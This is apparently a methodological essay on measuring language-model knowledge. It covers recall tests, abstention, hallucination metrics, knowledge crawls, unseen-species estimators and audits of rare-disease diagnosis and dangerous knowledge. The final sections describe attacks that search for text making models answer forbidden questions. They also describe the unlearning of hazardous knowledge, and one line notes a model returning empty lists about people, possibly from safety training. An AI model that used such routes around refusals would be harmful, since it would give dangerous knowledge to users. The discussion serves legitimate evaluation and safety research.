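GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and both reverse questions for 74%, but it passes all four for only about 65%. Counting only direct questions would therefore cut its recall failures from about 35% of encoded facts to 17%. That is still far more than the 5% of facts it fails to encode, so the definitions probably exaggerate the recall problem rather than create it. A fairer comparison would require the same number of passes for encoding as for recall and report the results for each popularity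 band.

The passage may also let a model infer an answer it never stored. The passages average 116 words and can contain dates, places and the names of colleagues. Gemma 3 1B encodes only 14.3% of the facts, so most answers are not obvious from the passage. But a stronger model can infer more from the same clues, which could explain some of the rise from 14% to 98%. Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended would show how often it can guess the answers.

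Calderon and colleagues also report that, with thinking, the leading reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they encode but don't otherwise know, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they don't encode. This fits the idea that thinking helps a model find stored facts, but we would also expect it if encoded facts were simply easier, since a model that already passes three of the four questions needs less help than one that passes none.

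### A hint of one token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested the idea of failed recall with a much smaller hint. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers longer than one token.

The hint also gives information away. Somebody who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing. To check for this, the researchers took questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices. They gave the model either that token or an incorrect one that fit the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. Four models continued the correct start more confidently than the incorrect one in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance. These rates would result if a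 model recognized the correct start in between a fifth and a third of cases, always preferred it then, and chose at random in the rest.

Clues in the question, such as a name that suggests a nationality, could produce part of that preference. Still, this is good evidence that models give some wrong answers despite having stored the relevant knowledge. It is weaker evidence about rare facts, because the English questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and a similar set, which favor things people ask about.

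### Facts outside WikiProfile's frame

The high encoding rates also depend on which facts the test could include. The researchers sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and used only their opening paragraphs. They wanted facts "likely encoded by LLMs", so that there would be something to measure even in small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out 33,709 candidate answers and classified 12,031 as suitable, and the researchers reduced these to 5,000 to balance topics and types of answer.

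Gemini then wrote the questions, and a fact was dropped if any of its questions failed a check. One check required a web search to find a single clear answer. The largest loss, 31.5% of the facts at that stage, came from a check that the direct and reverse questions formed a valid and nontrivial pair. About 2,200 facts survived. The researchers read the 237 that four leading models had all partly failed and removed 43 as faulty. This is mild selection on the outcome and could have raised the leading models' scores by up to about two points.

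A "rare" fact in WikiProfile is therefore one from the opening of a little-read Wikipedia article, with a clear answer that a search engine can find. The result shows that the strongest models of 2025 usually had the answers to such facts stored in some form. It is little evidence of what models know about a village mayor with no article, an unusual repair procedure, or a fact that does not appear on the web. If facts like those in WikiProfile made up a tenth of a target population and a model encoded 95% of them, it could encode anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5% of the whole population. Calderon and colleagues caution that the test covers relatively prominent facts and that the findings may not carry over to other sources.

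### Abstention as nonresponse

A model's refusal to answer is like nonresponse in a survey, which biases an estimate when the people who don't respond differ from those who do. The questions a model declines nearly always differ from those it answers, because a model tends to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

Models also abstain more often on obscure subjects. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which people models recognize, refusals were frequent for little-known people and close to zero for famous ones. Some models refused often, while others always produced a confident biography. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that answers only about familiar subjects will underserve people who ask about obscure ones.

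Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions about popular subjects and gets 85 right, and answers 20 of 100 questions about obscure subjects and gets 16 right. Its accuracy over all the questions is 85% for popular subjects and 16% for obscure ones, a gap of 69 points. If only the questions it answered are counted, its accuracy is 89% and 80%, a gap of 9 points.

WikiProfile has a minor version of this problem, since its grading excludes replies in which the model declines. A model that answers correctly twice and declines six times passes the question. Replies that the marking model could not classify as right or wrong were under 5% of the total, so the effect on these 13 models is small, but it could be large for a model that declines more often.

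How often a model declines to answer depends on more than what it knows. Robertson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of entities correctly, but Llama was wrong about 30.0% and declined 31.2%, while Gemma was wrong about 58.7% and declined 2.5%.

The wording of the question also matters. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as the "Battle for Wagner". Six models treated them as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. Models that declined to answer more often about invented things also tended to decline more often about real ones, so a high abstention rate may reflect general caution as much as good judgment.

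An evaluator may want to know how a model would have scored if it had answered every question. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats abstentions as missing data and shows when this score can be estimated. The method requires the decision to abstain to be partly random, so that every question has some chance of being answered, and the test data to be independent of the training data. A model that declines the same obscure question every time violates the first requirement, and a test of memorized facts usually violates the second by design. Without further evidence, the model in the example could score anywhere from 16% to 96% on obscure subjects.

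The practical solution is to ask the model again for its best guess on each question it declined to answer. Some guesses will be correct by luck, so the evaluator should report the results of both runs.

### What a hallucination rate is a rate of

For AA-Omniscience, the professional-knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, Jackson and colleagues count correct answers (c), partially correct ones (p), incorrect ones (i) and abstentions (a), and report three measures:

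accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Accuracy and the net score use every question. The hallucination rate uses only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, which are a different set for each model. Here are two invented models on the same 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 200 |
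| Incorrect | 200 | 200 |
| Declined | 200 | 600 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 20% |
| Net score | 40 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 200/400 = 50% | 200/800 = 25% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 200/800 = 25% | 200/400 = 50% |

Both models give 200 wrong answers, but A's hallucination rate is twice B's because A has fewer questions left to decline. Yet an answer from A is half as likely to be wrong as an answer from B.

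Published results show the same effect. At the test's launch, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which were 61% of the total for GPT-5 and 84% for Haiku, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%. Leaving aside partially correct answers, 56% of GPT-5's answers were wrong and 58% of Haiku's. The hallucination rate describes how a model behaves when it doesn't have the answer, and an evaluator comparing two models on this behavior should use the questions that both failed to answer correctly.

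The net score avoids the changing denominator but depends on a judgment about how heavily to penalize wrong answers. A wrong answer cancels a right one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model has a better than even chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost half a point, as Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version, guessing would raise it above a one-in-three chance. Under the present rule, a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth of the 36 models at launch.

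### When one reference answer hides a failure

A reply can also be correct but incomplete, and a test with one reference answer per question won't detect the omission. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, which is built from 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and others give August 27, the date of her baptism. The prompt tells models to state all the values they recall from reputable sources.

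The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave all the recorded answers for 52.4% of the questions, some of them for 45.3%, and none for 2.4%. If each question had only one reference answer, the same replies could score as high as 97.6%, because a partial answer would be marked correct if it included that one.

A model may omit an answer for reasons other than forgetting it. For one question, sources report that a New Zealand marriage bill passed its first reading with either 78 or 80 votes in favor, and 80 is the corrected count. A model that gives only 80 may have forgotten 78 or sensibly left it out.

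The questions are also "obscure" in a limited sense. Pan and colleagues started from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, but many of the subjects, including Marilyn Monroe, are famous. Kimi K3's lead of two points over Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be chance, since the 1,094 questions come from only 402 disagreements.

How often each version of a fact appears online helps explain the pattern. Models failed completely less often when more documents supported the more common version, and gave complete answers more often when more documents supported the rarer one. Even a fact about a very famous person can therefore have a version that rarely appears online. Turning on reasoning raised complete recall by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the model had stored some of the missing versions, although reasoning may also have made it more likely to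 mention a second date.

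## Asking the model to list what it knows

A fixed list of questions tests only the knowledge that somebody thought to ask about. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls this availability bias and avoids it by having the model supply the facts. An evaluator can then check those facts and try to estimate how many more the model knows but did not list.

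### Crawling from subject to subject

The GPTKB method starts from one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model lists facts about Bush as triples and picks out the named things among the objects, such as MIT. It then does the same for each of those, and so on. The crawl reaches Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. The researchers stopped after ten layers, by which point GPT-4o mini had produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects in 27 hours, at a cost of $3,500.

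*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the crawl with GPT-4.1. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) adds a step that checks, each time a name comes up, whether the collection already includes the thing that name refers to. For each version, an automated checker compared about 1,000 triples with web search results.

| Version | Triples | Subjects | Triples confirmed | Subjects in Wikidata |
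|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101 million | 2.9 million | 31% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 75.5% | 43% |
| 2.0 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 92.8% | 63% |

Part of the last improvement comes from the subject descriptions stored in version 2.0, which let the checker determine whether "Munich" means the city or the film. Without them, the checker confirmed only 80.0% of the triples, not far above the rate for version 1.5.

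More than a third of the subjects in version 2.0 would be missing from any sampling frame based on Wikidata. But the crawl has its own frame, since it reaches a subject only through a chain of the model's answers. Counting triples can also overstate the number of facts, because the same subject may appear under several names. The first version lists the river Elbe under five.

The answers also vary from one attempt to the next. When Hu, Nguyen and colleagues asked about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 of the lists contained about 21 triples each, but 79 different triples in total. A single list contained roughly a quarter of that total, though some of the differences were only in wording.

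*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) limited the crawl to narrow topics to see whether it would end. Ten crawls about ancient Babylon with GPT-4.1 mini all ended on their own, after about three hours and 1,670 named things. About half of what one crawl found also appeared in another under exactly the same name, and agreement was better for well-known things. A crawl with Llama 4 Scout was still running after 96 hours, with 440,000 named things and mostly made-up facts. The length of a model's list is therefore a poor measure of its knowledge.

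### Measuring what the model leaves out

*Beyond Questions*, a later paper by the same two researchers, introduces BeQu, a test of both what a model outputs and what it omits. The researchers drew random Wikipedia titles and kept those with an article of at least 2,000 characters and at least 10 Wikidata statements. A language model then removed titles it classified as uninformative, ambiguous or unsuitable, until 10,000 remained. Even the obscure subjects in BeQu are therefore fairly well documented.

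For each subject, the builders collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, and a model extracted reference facts from the article and from short excerpts of the other pages. The tested model must list everything it knows about the subject, or return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the documents support. Recall is the share of the reference facts that the model's list covers. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The researchers tested 20 models on 500 subjects and gave each subject equal weight.

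| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 26.4% | 0.378 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 25.0% | 0.370 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 34.9% | 0.370 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 8.9% | 0.160 |

GPT-5.4 has the highest F1, but its lead over the two Gemini models is within the variation between runs. No model's recall exceeds 35%.

A model with low recall may still know the facts it leaves out. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17.2% at low reasoning effort to 30.6% at high effort, mostly because it answered more often. It returned 90 empty lists at low effort and 15 at high effort. In a separate test by type of subject, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of safety training.

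The recall figures also depend on the size of the document collection. In a sample of 100 subjects, 20 documents held only 41% of the information in 200 documents. Measured against the larger collection, GPT-5.4's recall could be from 11%, if it stated none of the additional facts, to 70%, if it stated all of them.

### A popularity effect that changes direction

A smaller experiment divided the subjects into three bands by their number of Wikidata statements, with 200 subjects from each band.

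| Model and measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.4, recall | 34.0% | 34.0% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 35.4% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

(This experiment used a different marking model, so its recall figures are not comparable with the 35% maximum above.)

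On popular subjects, GPT-5.4's precision is about 7 points lower and its recall is 13 points higher, so whether it appears to do better or worse on them depends on which measure an evaluator uses. For DeepSeek, both measures rise with popularity. The fall in GPT-5.4's precision could be partly chance, because the margin of error is about 6 points even before allowing for several statements about the same subject. The evidence for the rise in recall is stronger.

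The two measures can easily disagree because they have different denominators. Suppose a model lists facts about a village and a capital city:

| | Village | Capital city |
|---|---|---|
| Reference facts | 20 | 200 |
| Facts the model states | 5 | 60 |
| Stated facts that the documents support | 4 | 36 |
| Precision | 80% | 60% |
| Recall | 20% | 18% |

Both percentages are lower for the city, even though the model gives nine times as many supported facts about it. A long list tends to go beyond the facts the model recalls most reliably, and BeQu's prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for popular subjects, compared with 5 or 10 for others.

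Two other effects can lower precision on popular subjects relative to obscure ones. Twenty documents probably cover a smaller share of what people have written about a capital than about a village, so more true statements about the capital go unconfirmed. Empty lists can raise precision on obscure subjects, just as abstentions raise accuracy on the questions a model answers. Publishing the number of supported statements and empty lists in each band would help readers tell these effects apart.

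### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, present the problem as an urn of colored balls. Suppose somebody draws 100 balls, putting each one back, and 20 of the colors appear exactly once. The chance that the next ball will have a new color is then about 20 in 100:

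chance of something new ≈ n₁ / n

where n₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of draws. To see why, set aside one of the 100 draws at random and treat it as the next one. Its color is new to the other 99 only if that color appeared once, which is true of 20 draws in 100.

This is the Good–Turing estimator, which Jack Good published in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to Good's code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The estimator gives an estimate of what share of the urn's contents have unseen colors, but not of how many unseen colors there are, which could be two or two thousand.

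In 1956, Good and George Toulmin extended the idea to the number of new kinds. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, illustrate it with the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. Corbet caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times, and wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. If the new sample is t times as large as the old one, the estimate is

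new species = t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

With t = 1, Corbet's figures give 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75. The 118 is roughly the number of butterflies from new species that Corbet would catch, and the later terms correct for catching the same new species more than once.

The formula becomes unreliable when t is much above 1. Corbet caught six species 15 times each, so for a return trip twice as long, the term for those species alone is 6 × 2¹⁵, or 196,608. Smoothed versions multiply each term by a weight that shrinks fast enough to control this growth. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that such estimators work for t up to roughly the logarithm of the sample size, and that no method can reliably predict much further without assumptions about the population.

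### How many theorems a model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply a smoothed estimator to language models in a method called KnowSum, which has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times.
2. Discard answers that an outside source does not confirm.
3. Merge different names for the same thing.
4. Count how many things appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
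5. Estimate how many more would appear with further asking, and add them to the number already seen.

For mathematics, the researchers planned to ask each model 30,000 times for the names of 20 theorems, encouraging variety and rare examples. They looked up each name on Wikipedia and two mathematical sites. The estimates are for t = 100, which means 100 times as many further requests.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
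|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that adding the unseen theorems moves GPT-4o ahead of GPT-3.5, as one would expect. But the table also lists more than six times as many known theorems for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is hard to believe.

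### Repetition that looks like ignorance

Some models probably give almost the same list every time. Gemini 1.5 Flash named the Pythagorean theorem in response to all 30,000 requests, and DeepSeek-V3 named it 29,999 times. Claude's most frequent theorems each appear about 5,000 times, which suggests that its figures come from about 5,000 nearly identical lists rather than 30,000.

KnowSum's sampling frame is the set of answers the model tends to give to one prompt. Suppose a model knows 5,000 theorems but always names one of the same 100. After thousands of requests, each of those 100 has appeared many times and no theorem has appeared only once, so KnowSum estimates a total of 100. The other 4,900 have an inclusion probability of practically zero, like people without telephones in a telephone poll.

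*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes how much one could discover from how much one will discover. KnowSum estimates the second, and its estimate changes with how the model is queried. Clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature (a setting that makes replies more random) all raised both the observed and the estimated totals, although the models' stored knowledge stayed the same.

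The extrapolation is also fragile. Li and colleagues checked it by hiding part of the data and predicting what was in it. The predictions were accurate, but only for t between 1 and 3. The logarithm of 600,000 theorem names is about 13, so t = 100 is well outside the range in which theory offers much support. With the settings used for Claude, the estimated number of unseen theorems is approximately

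7.7n₁ − 26.4n₂ + 52.4n₃ − 65.2n₄ + 52.0n₅ − 25.9n₆ + 7.4n₇ − 0.9n₈

If one theorem that Claude listed three times had come up a fourth time, the estimate would be about 118 lower, a drop larger than the 81 unseen theorems in Claude's total.

The researchers chose t = 100 because the estimates level off at around t = 80. However, the weights in the formula approach fixed values (8, −28, 56 and so on) as t grows, so the estimates would level off whatever the data. The leveling off is therefore not evidence that the model has no more theorems to list.

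### When the estimate is valid, and when to ask directly

A count of this kind is valid for what a model would list in a modest number of further requests with the same prompt and settings. The requests have to be independent, but the names within a list are not, because a model avoids repeating itself and tends to follow one famous theorem with another. Eriksson compares the requests to independent packs of trading cards and the names to the cards inside them, and shows that the unsmoothed estimator still works for short extrapolations when it treats each pack as a single draw.

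The checking and merging also have to be nearly perfect. A misspelled name that goes uncaught and appears once looks like a rare theorem, and at t = 100 it adds nearly 8 unseen theorems to the estimate. To treat the result as the model's total knowledge, an evaluator would also need evidence that everything the model knows has a reasonable chance of appearing, which is the hardest condition to meet.

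Direct questions avoid that problem because the evaluator chooses what to ask about. KnowSum's results on medicine suggest that this can make a large difference. It estimates from lists of diseases that the small Llama model knows 3,002 and Claude 686. But when the researchers gave both models biomedical questions with supporting documents, Claude scored 16.7% on questions that ask for a list, against 4.0% for Llama, and 8.2% against 3.5% on questions with a short factual answer. Llama did slightly better on yes-or-no questions. These tasks test reading as well as knowledge, so they don't show which model knows more diseases, but they give little reason to think that Llama knows four times as many.

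A direct test would be easy to run for theorems. The reference sites contain 2,558 entries with "theorem" in the name. An evaluator could draw 300 at random and ask each model to state them, which would also test more than whether the model can produce a name. If Claude stated 80% correctly, it would know about 2,050 of the 2,558, give or take 110, which is ten times KnowSum's estimate.

Direct questions still miss anything that is not on the evaluator's list, and open-ended listing is most useful for finding those items. An evaluator can pool the confirmed items from several models' lists, remove those already on the evaluator's list, and ask every model about a random sample of the rest. A model that tends to repeat itself is then tested on the same items as one that gives varied lists. Models that supplied many of the pooled items will have an advantage, so the evaluator should report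 results separately by the model that supplied each item.

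## What this means for audits of capability and hazard

Evaluations that support a decision about a model need different question sets and weights depending on the decision. A company comparing general assistants needs an average-knowledge audit, which measures how much each model knows on average. A hospital needs a reliance audit, which finds where a model fails the doctors and patients who rely on it. A government safety institute may need a hazard audit, which checks whether a model knows any of a fairly small set of dangerous facts.

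| Audit | List to draw from | Weights | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge | All facts in the intended population | Equal, or by how often people ask | Mean accuracy |
| Reliance | Cases that users bring to the model, with extra rare ones | Number of cases × cost of an error | Accuracy by group, and expected harm |
| Hazard | Dangerous facts | Severity of the harm a fact could support | Which grave facts the model knows, and an upper limit for the rest |

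An auditor can learn almost nothing about hazard from a model's mean accuracy. Suppose a population of 10 million facts includes 20,000 dangerous ones, and a model has 60% accuracy on both the dangerous facts and the rest. If its developer removed every dangerous fact from the model, its mean accuracy would fall from 60% to 59.88%. A test of famous facts would probably show no change.

### Accuracy by how rare a disease is

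Medicine is a good field for studying reliance because Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, records how common many of them are. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to break down results on 2,000 published patient records. Each record lists a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and a confirmed diagnosis. The model saw only the findings and ranked five possible diseases, and its answer counted as correct if the confirmed disease came first.

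All the diseases are rare, but the models did worse on the rarest ones. Eight small open models got between 7% and 41% of patients right when the disease affects at least 1 person in 100,000. For rarer diseases, which the researchers call ultra-rare, none got more than 4.6% right. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, scored 49.5% on the first group and 22.4% on the ultra-rare diseases.

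An audit that tests only the less rare diseases can miss large differences between models on ultra-rare ones. Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both scored 40.5% on the less rare diseases, but on the ultra-rare ones Qwen scored 4.2% and DeepSeek 15.8%.

The size of the drop depends on whether the test counts each patient or each disease as one item. The small models do roughly 9 to 25 times better on less rare diseases than on ultra-rare ones when each patient counts once, but only 2 to 6 times better when each disease counts once.

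Missing answers also affect the results. Among ultra-rare patients for whom DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a usable answer in both settings, turning on reasoning raised its score by 1.9 points. The overall scores show a larger gain of 3.8 points, from 18.6% to 22.4%, but with reasoning on, the model gave a usable answer for only 849 of the 939 patients, and the other 90 were harder cases.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies and found a similar pattern across tests. Average accuracy was 52.0% on the RareBench benchmark and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, the collection that Jiang and colleagues sampled. That 30-point gap is larger than the 17-point gap between plain language models and systems with search, extra training or several reasoning steps. Diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million make up 29.3%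 of RareBench and 52.8% of the Phenopacket Store.

Rarity is probably only part of the explanation. Another benchmark has nearly the same share of these very rare diseases as RareBench, yet plain models scored 16–20% on it, compared with 32–46% on RareBench. That benchmark has one patient per disease, while RareBench often has several. Nguyen and colleagues also rated every result they pooled as being at high risk of bias, usually because the test cases may have been in the models' training text.

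An evaluator comparing common and rare diseases needs many diseases in each group, not just many patients. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* found that four models did much better on a common lung disease than on a rare disease. Because the study compared only one disease of each kind, the result may reflect those two diseases more than rarity in general.

### When rare cases carry most of the harm

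The expected harm from a model's errors is

H = Σ nⱼ(1 − aⱼ)cⱼ

where nⱼ is the number of cases in group j, aⱼ is the model's accuracy on them, and cⱼ is the cost of one error. Suppose a clinic sees 950 patients with less rare diseases and 50 with ultra-rare ones. Missing a less rare disease costs 1 unit, and missing an ultra-rare one costs 50 because nobody else is likely to catch it. The patient numbers and costs are invented, but the accuracies in the next table come from Jiang and colleagues. The third system is not a language model but a simple program that compares a patient's findings with a database of disease profiles.

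| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare | Overall accuracy | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 4.2% | 38.7% | 2,960 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% | 39.3% | 2,670 |
| Matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% | 31.1% | 2,512 |

Ultra-rare diseases account for 5% of the patients but between 74% and 81% of the expected harm. The two language models differ by only 0.6 points in overall accuracy, but DeepSeek's errors do about 10% less harm. The matching program has the lowest accuracy and the lowest expected harm. Its expected harm is lower than DeepSeek's whenever missing an ultra-rare disease is more than about 18 times as harmful as missing a less rare one.

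But that last comparison is shaky, because the program's database and the patient records partly come from the same publications. Under the researchers' strictest correction for this overlap, the program's accuracy on ultra-rare cases could be as low as 5.2%. Its expected harm would then be about 3,020, the highest of the three.

A clinic cannot make the small models reliable enough by acting only on their most confident answers. If a model is right about 46 of 1,000 ultra-rare patients and the clinic acts on its 100 most confident answers, at most 46 of those can be right, even if the model's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. In general, if a model has accuracy p across all cases and answers only a share c of them, at most p/c of its answers can be right.

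Confidence rules can also leave out particular groups of patients. Jiang and colleagues had the matching program flag the cases where its first choice was furthest ahead of its second. It flagged none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, so people at their first appointment would rarely get a flagged answer. Yet the program was correct for 19.4% of those 217 patients, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings.

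### Lists of cases for a reliance audit

Whether models do better on rare or common diseases can depend on where the test cases come from. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 360 radiology teaching cases and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. On the teaching cases, nine of the ten did better on rare diseases than on common ones. On the routine cases, when the models saw only the patient's history, seven of the ten did better on common diseases.

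Teachers may choose rare diseases with distinctive signs, and models may have seen the teaching cases, which are online, during training. The two sets also used different official lists of rare diseases. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relied on the teaching cases could conclude that the model was especially good with rare diseases.

Hospitals label diagnoses with standard billing codes, but *MIMIC-RD* (2026) notes that more than half of Orphanet's rare-disease codes have no direct billing-code equivalent. An evaluator who searches for patients by billing code will therefore miss many rare diseases. The study looked for diagnoses in doctors' notes instead.

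Badhe and colleagues describe a comparable problem in law. Models can do well on standardized bar-exam questions but often invent answers about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and rarely cited cases. A tenant fighting an eviction is likely to need those rules, so a bar-exam score is poor evidence that the model will help the tenant.

### Choosing questions about dangerous knowledge

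Hazard audits usually start from what experts consider dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Specialists first described how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions about knowledge the attacker would need. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

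The test's questions are meant to stand in for more dangerous ones. Each covers knowledge that comes before the dangerous step, a neighboring topic, or one component of a larger whole. The builders favored knowledge useful for attack over defense because they also wanted to use the test to measure the removal of knowledge from models.

The test's builders dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then screened each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the collection against US export controls. The builders left out some areas of biology because they would not list them in public. The test has changed since then. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, describes a version with 3,668 questions, so scores from different papers may be based on different sets of questions.

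Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its 322 questions, written with the help of dozens of virologists, are about solving practical problems in laboratory work. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. This is strong evidence that o3 could answer such questions better than most specialists. It doesn't show what share of practical virology o3 knew, because the questions are not a random sample of that knowledge.

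AI developers also run their own tests. When WMDP appeared, these were mostly private and covered a few specific routes to harm, so Li and colleagues warned that a low score on them did not guarantee safety across the wider range of possible misuse. WMDP, the test Li and colleagues built, covers more topics, but a low score on it does not guarantee safety on the topics it leaves out.

### The error from leaving out the worst items

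Leaving sensitive items out of a public test is responsible, but it causes coverage error because the test omits the items that matter most. Suppose experts list 5,000 dangerous facts, of which 1,000 are too sensitive to use, and a model knows 5% of the other 4,000. It could know anywhere from 4% of the full list, if it knows none of the sensitive facts, to 24%, if it knows all of them. If the score weights facts by severity and the sensitive ones make up 80% of the total weight, the range is 1% to 81%.

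Li and colleagues kept 122 of the biology questions they had removed from their public set as too sensitive, and used them as a private test. Two open models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after the researchers removed knowledge from the models.

This makes a large coverage error less likely for those two models. But with 122 questions the margin of error is 8 or 9 points, and both models are far weaker than current ones. The private questions were also written for a public test and then rejected by a reviewer, so facts that the experts never considered writing about remain untested.

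Scores on four-option questions can also hide remaining knowledge, because guessing alone gives 25%. After the removal, the open model Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on the biology questions, down from 65.5%. Corrected for guessing, that is (29.3 − 25)/75, or about 6% of questions answered from knowledge. With about 1,500 questions, the 95% range is roughly 3% to 9%. A model that scores "near chance" can therefore still answer dozens of questions correctly without guessing.

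### What zero correct answers can prove

Suppose an evaluator has a list of 20,000 dangerous facts, draws 300 at random, asks about each in a way that the model cannot answer by guessing, and gets no correct answers. If the model knew a share p of the list, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model knows less than about 1% of the list. When no answers are correct, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of questions.

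One percent of 20,000 is still 200 facts. To bring the limit down to 20 facts, the evaluator needs about 2,800 random questions. Ruling out even one known fact with 95% confidence takes about 19,000 questions, nearly the whole list, so sampling works well for showing that a model knows little of a list but not that it knows nothing.

The bound also requires the facts to be drawn at random. If experts pick 300 of the 20,000 facts by judgment, each fact's chance of selection is unknown. The model could know none of the 300 and still know thousands of the remaining 19,700. This could happen if the experts concentrated on famous pathogens and the model learned most about obscure ones.

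Small tests of safeguards have the same weakness. After removing knowledge from the open model Yi-34B, Li and colleagues ran an automated attack that searches for text that will make a model answer a forbidden question. The attack failed on both questions they tried, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. Even if the questions had been drawn at random, two failures are compatible with an attack that succeeds on up to 78% of questions. The researchers fairly described the result as a qualitative check.

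### Refusal, failed recall and search

The calculation above assumes that the model answers correctly whenever it knows the fact. If it answers correctly only a fraction s of the time, the limit rises to about 1% divided by s. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro recalled 63% of the rare facts it had stored. At that rate, a model with zero correct answers in 300 could know up to about 315 facts instead of 200. If the model refuses every question, s is zero and the test gives no limit.

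Refusals are common in this kind of test because developers train models to decline dangerous requests. A user who finds a way around the refusal gets whatever knowledge the model has. An evaluator therefore needs to either test a version of the model without refusal training or make a serious attempt to get past the refusals, and should report refusals separately from wrong answers.

A low closed-book score may also matter little if the model can search. Li and colleagues note that most of the knowledge in their questions about one stage of biological work is easy to find online. A model with a browser can look up such facts without having memorized them. Closed-book tests are more informative about knowledge that is hard to find, and about models that people run without internet access.

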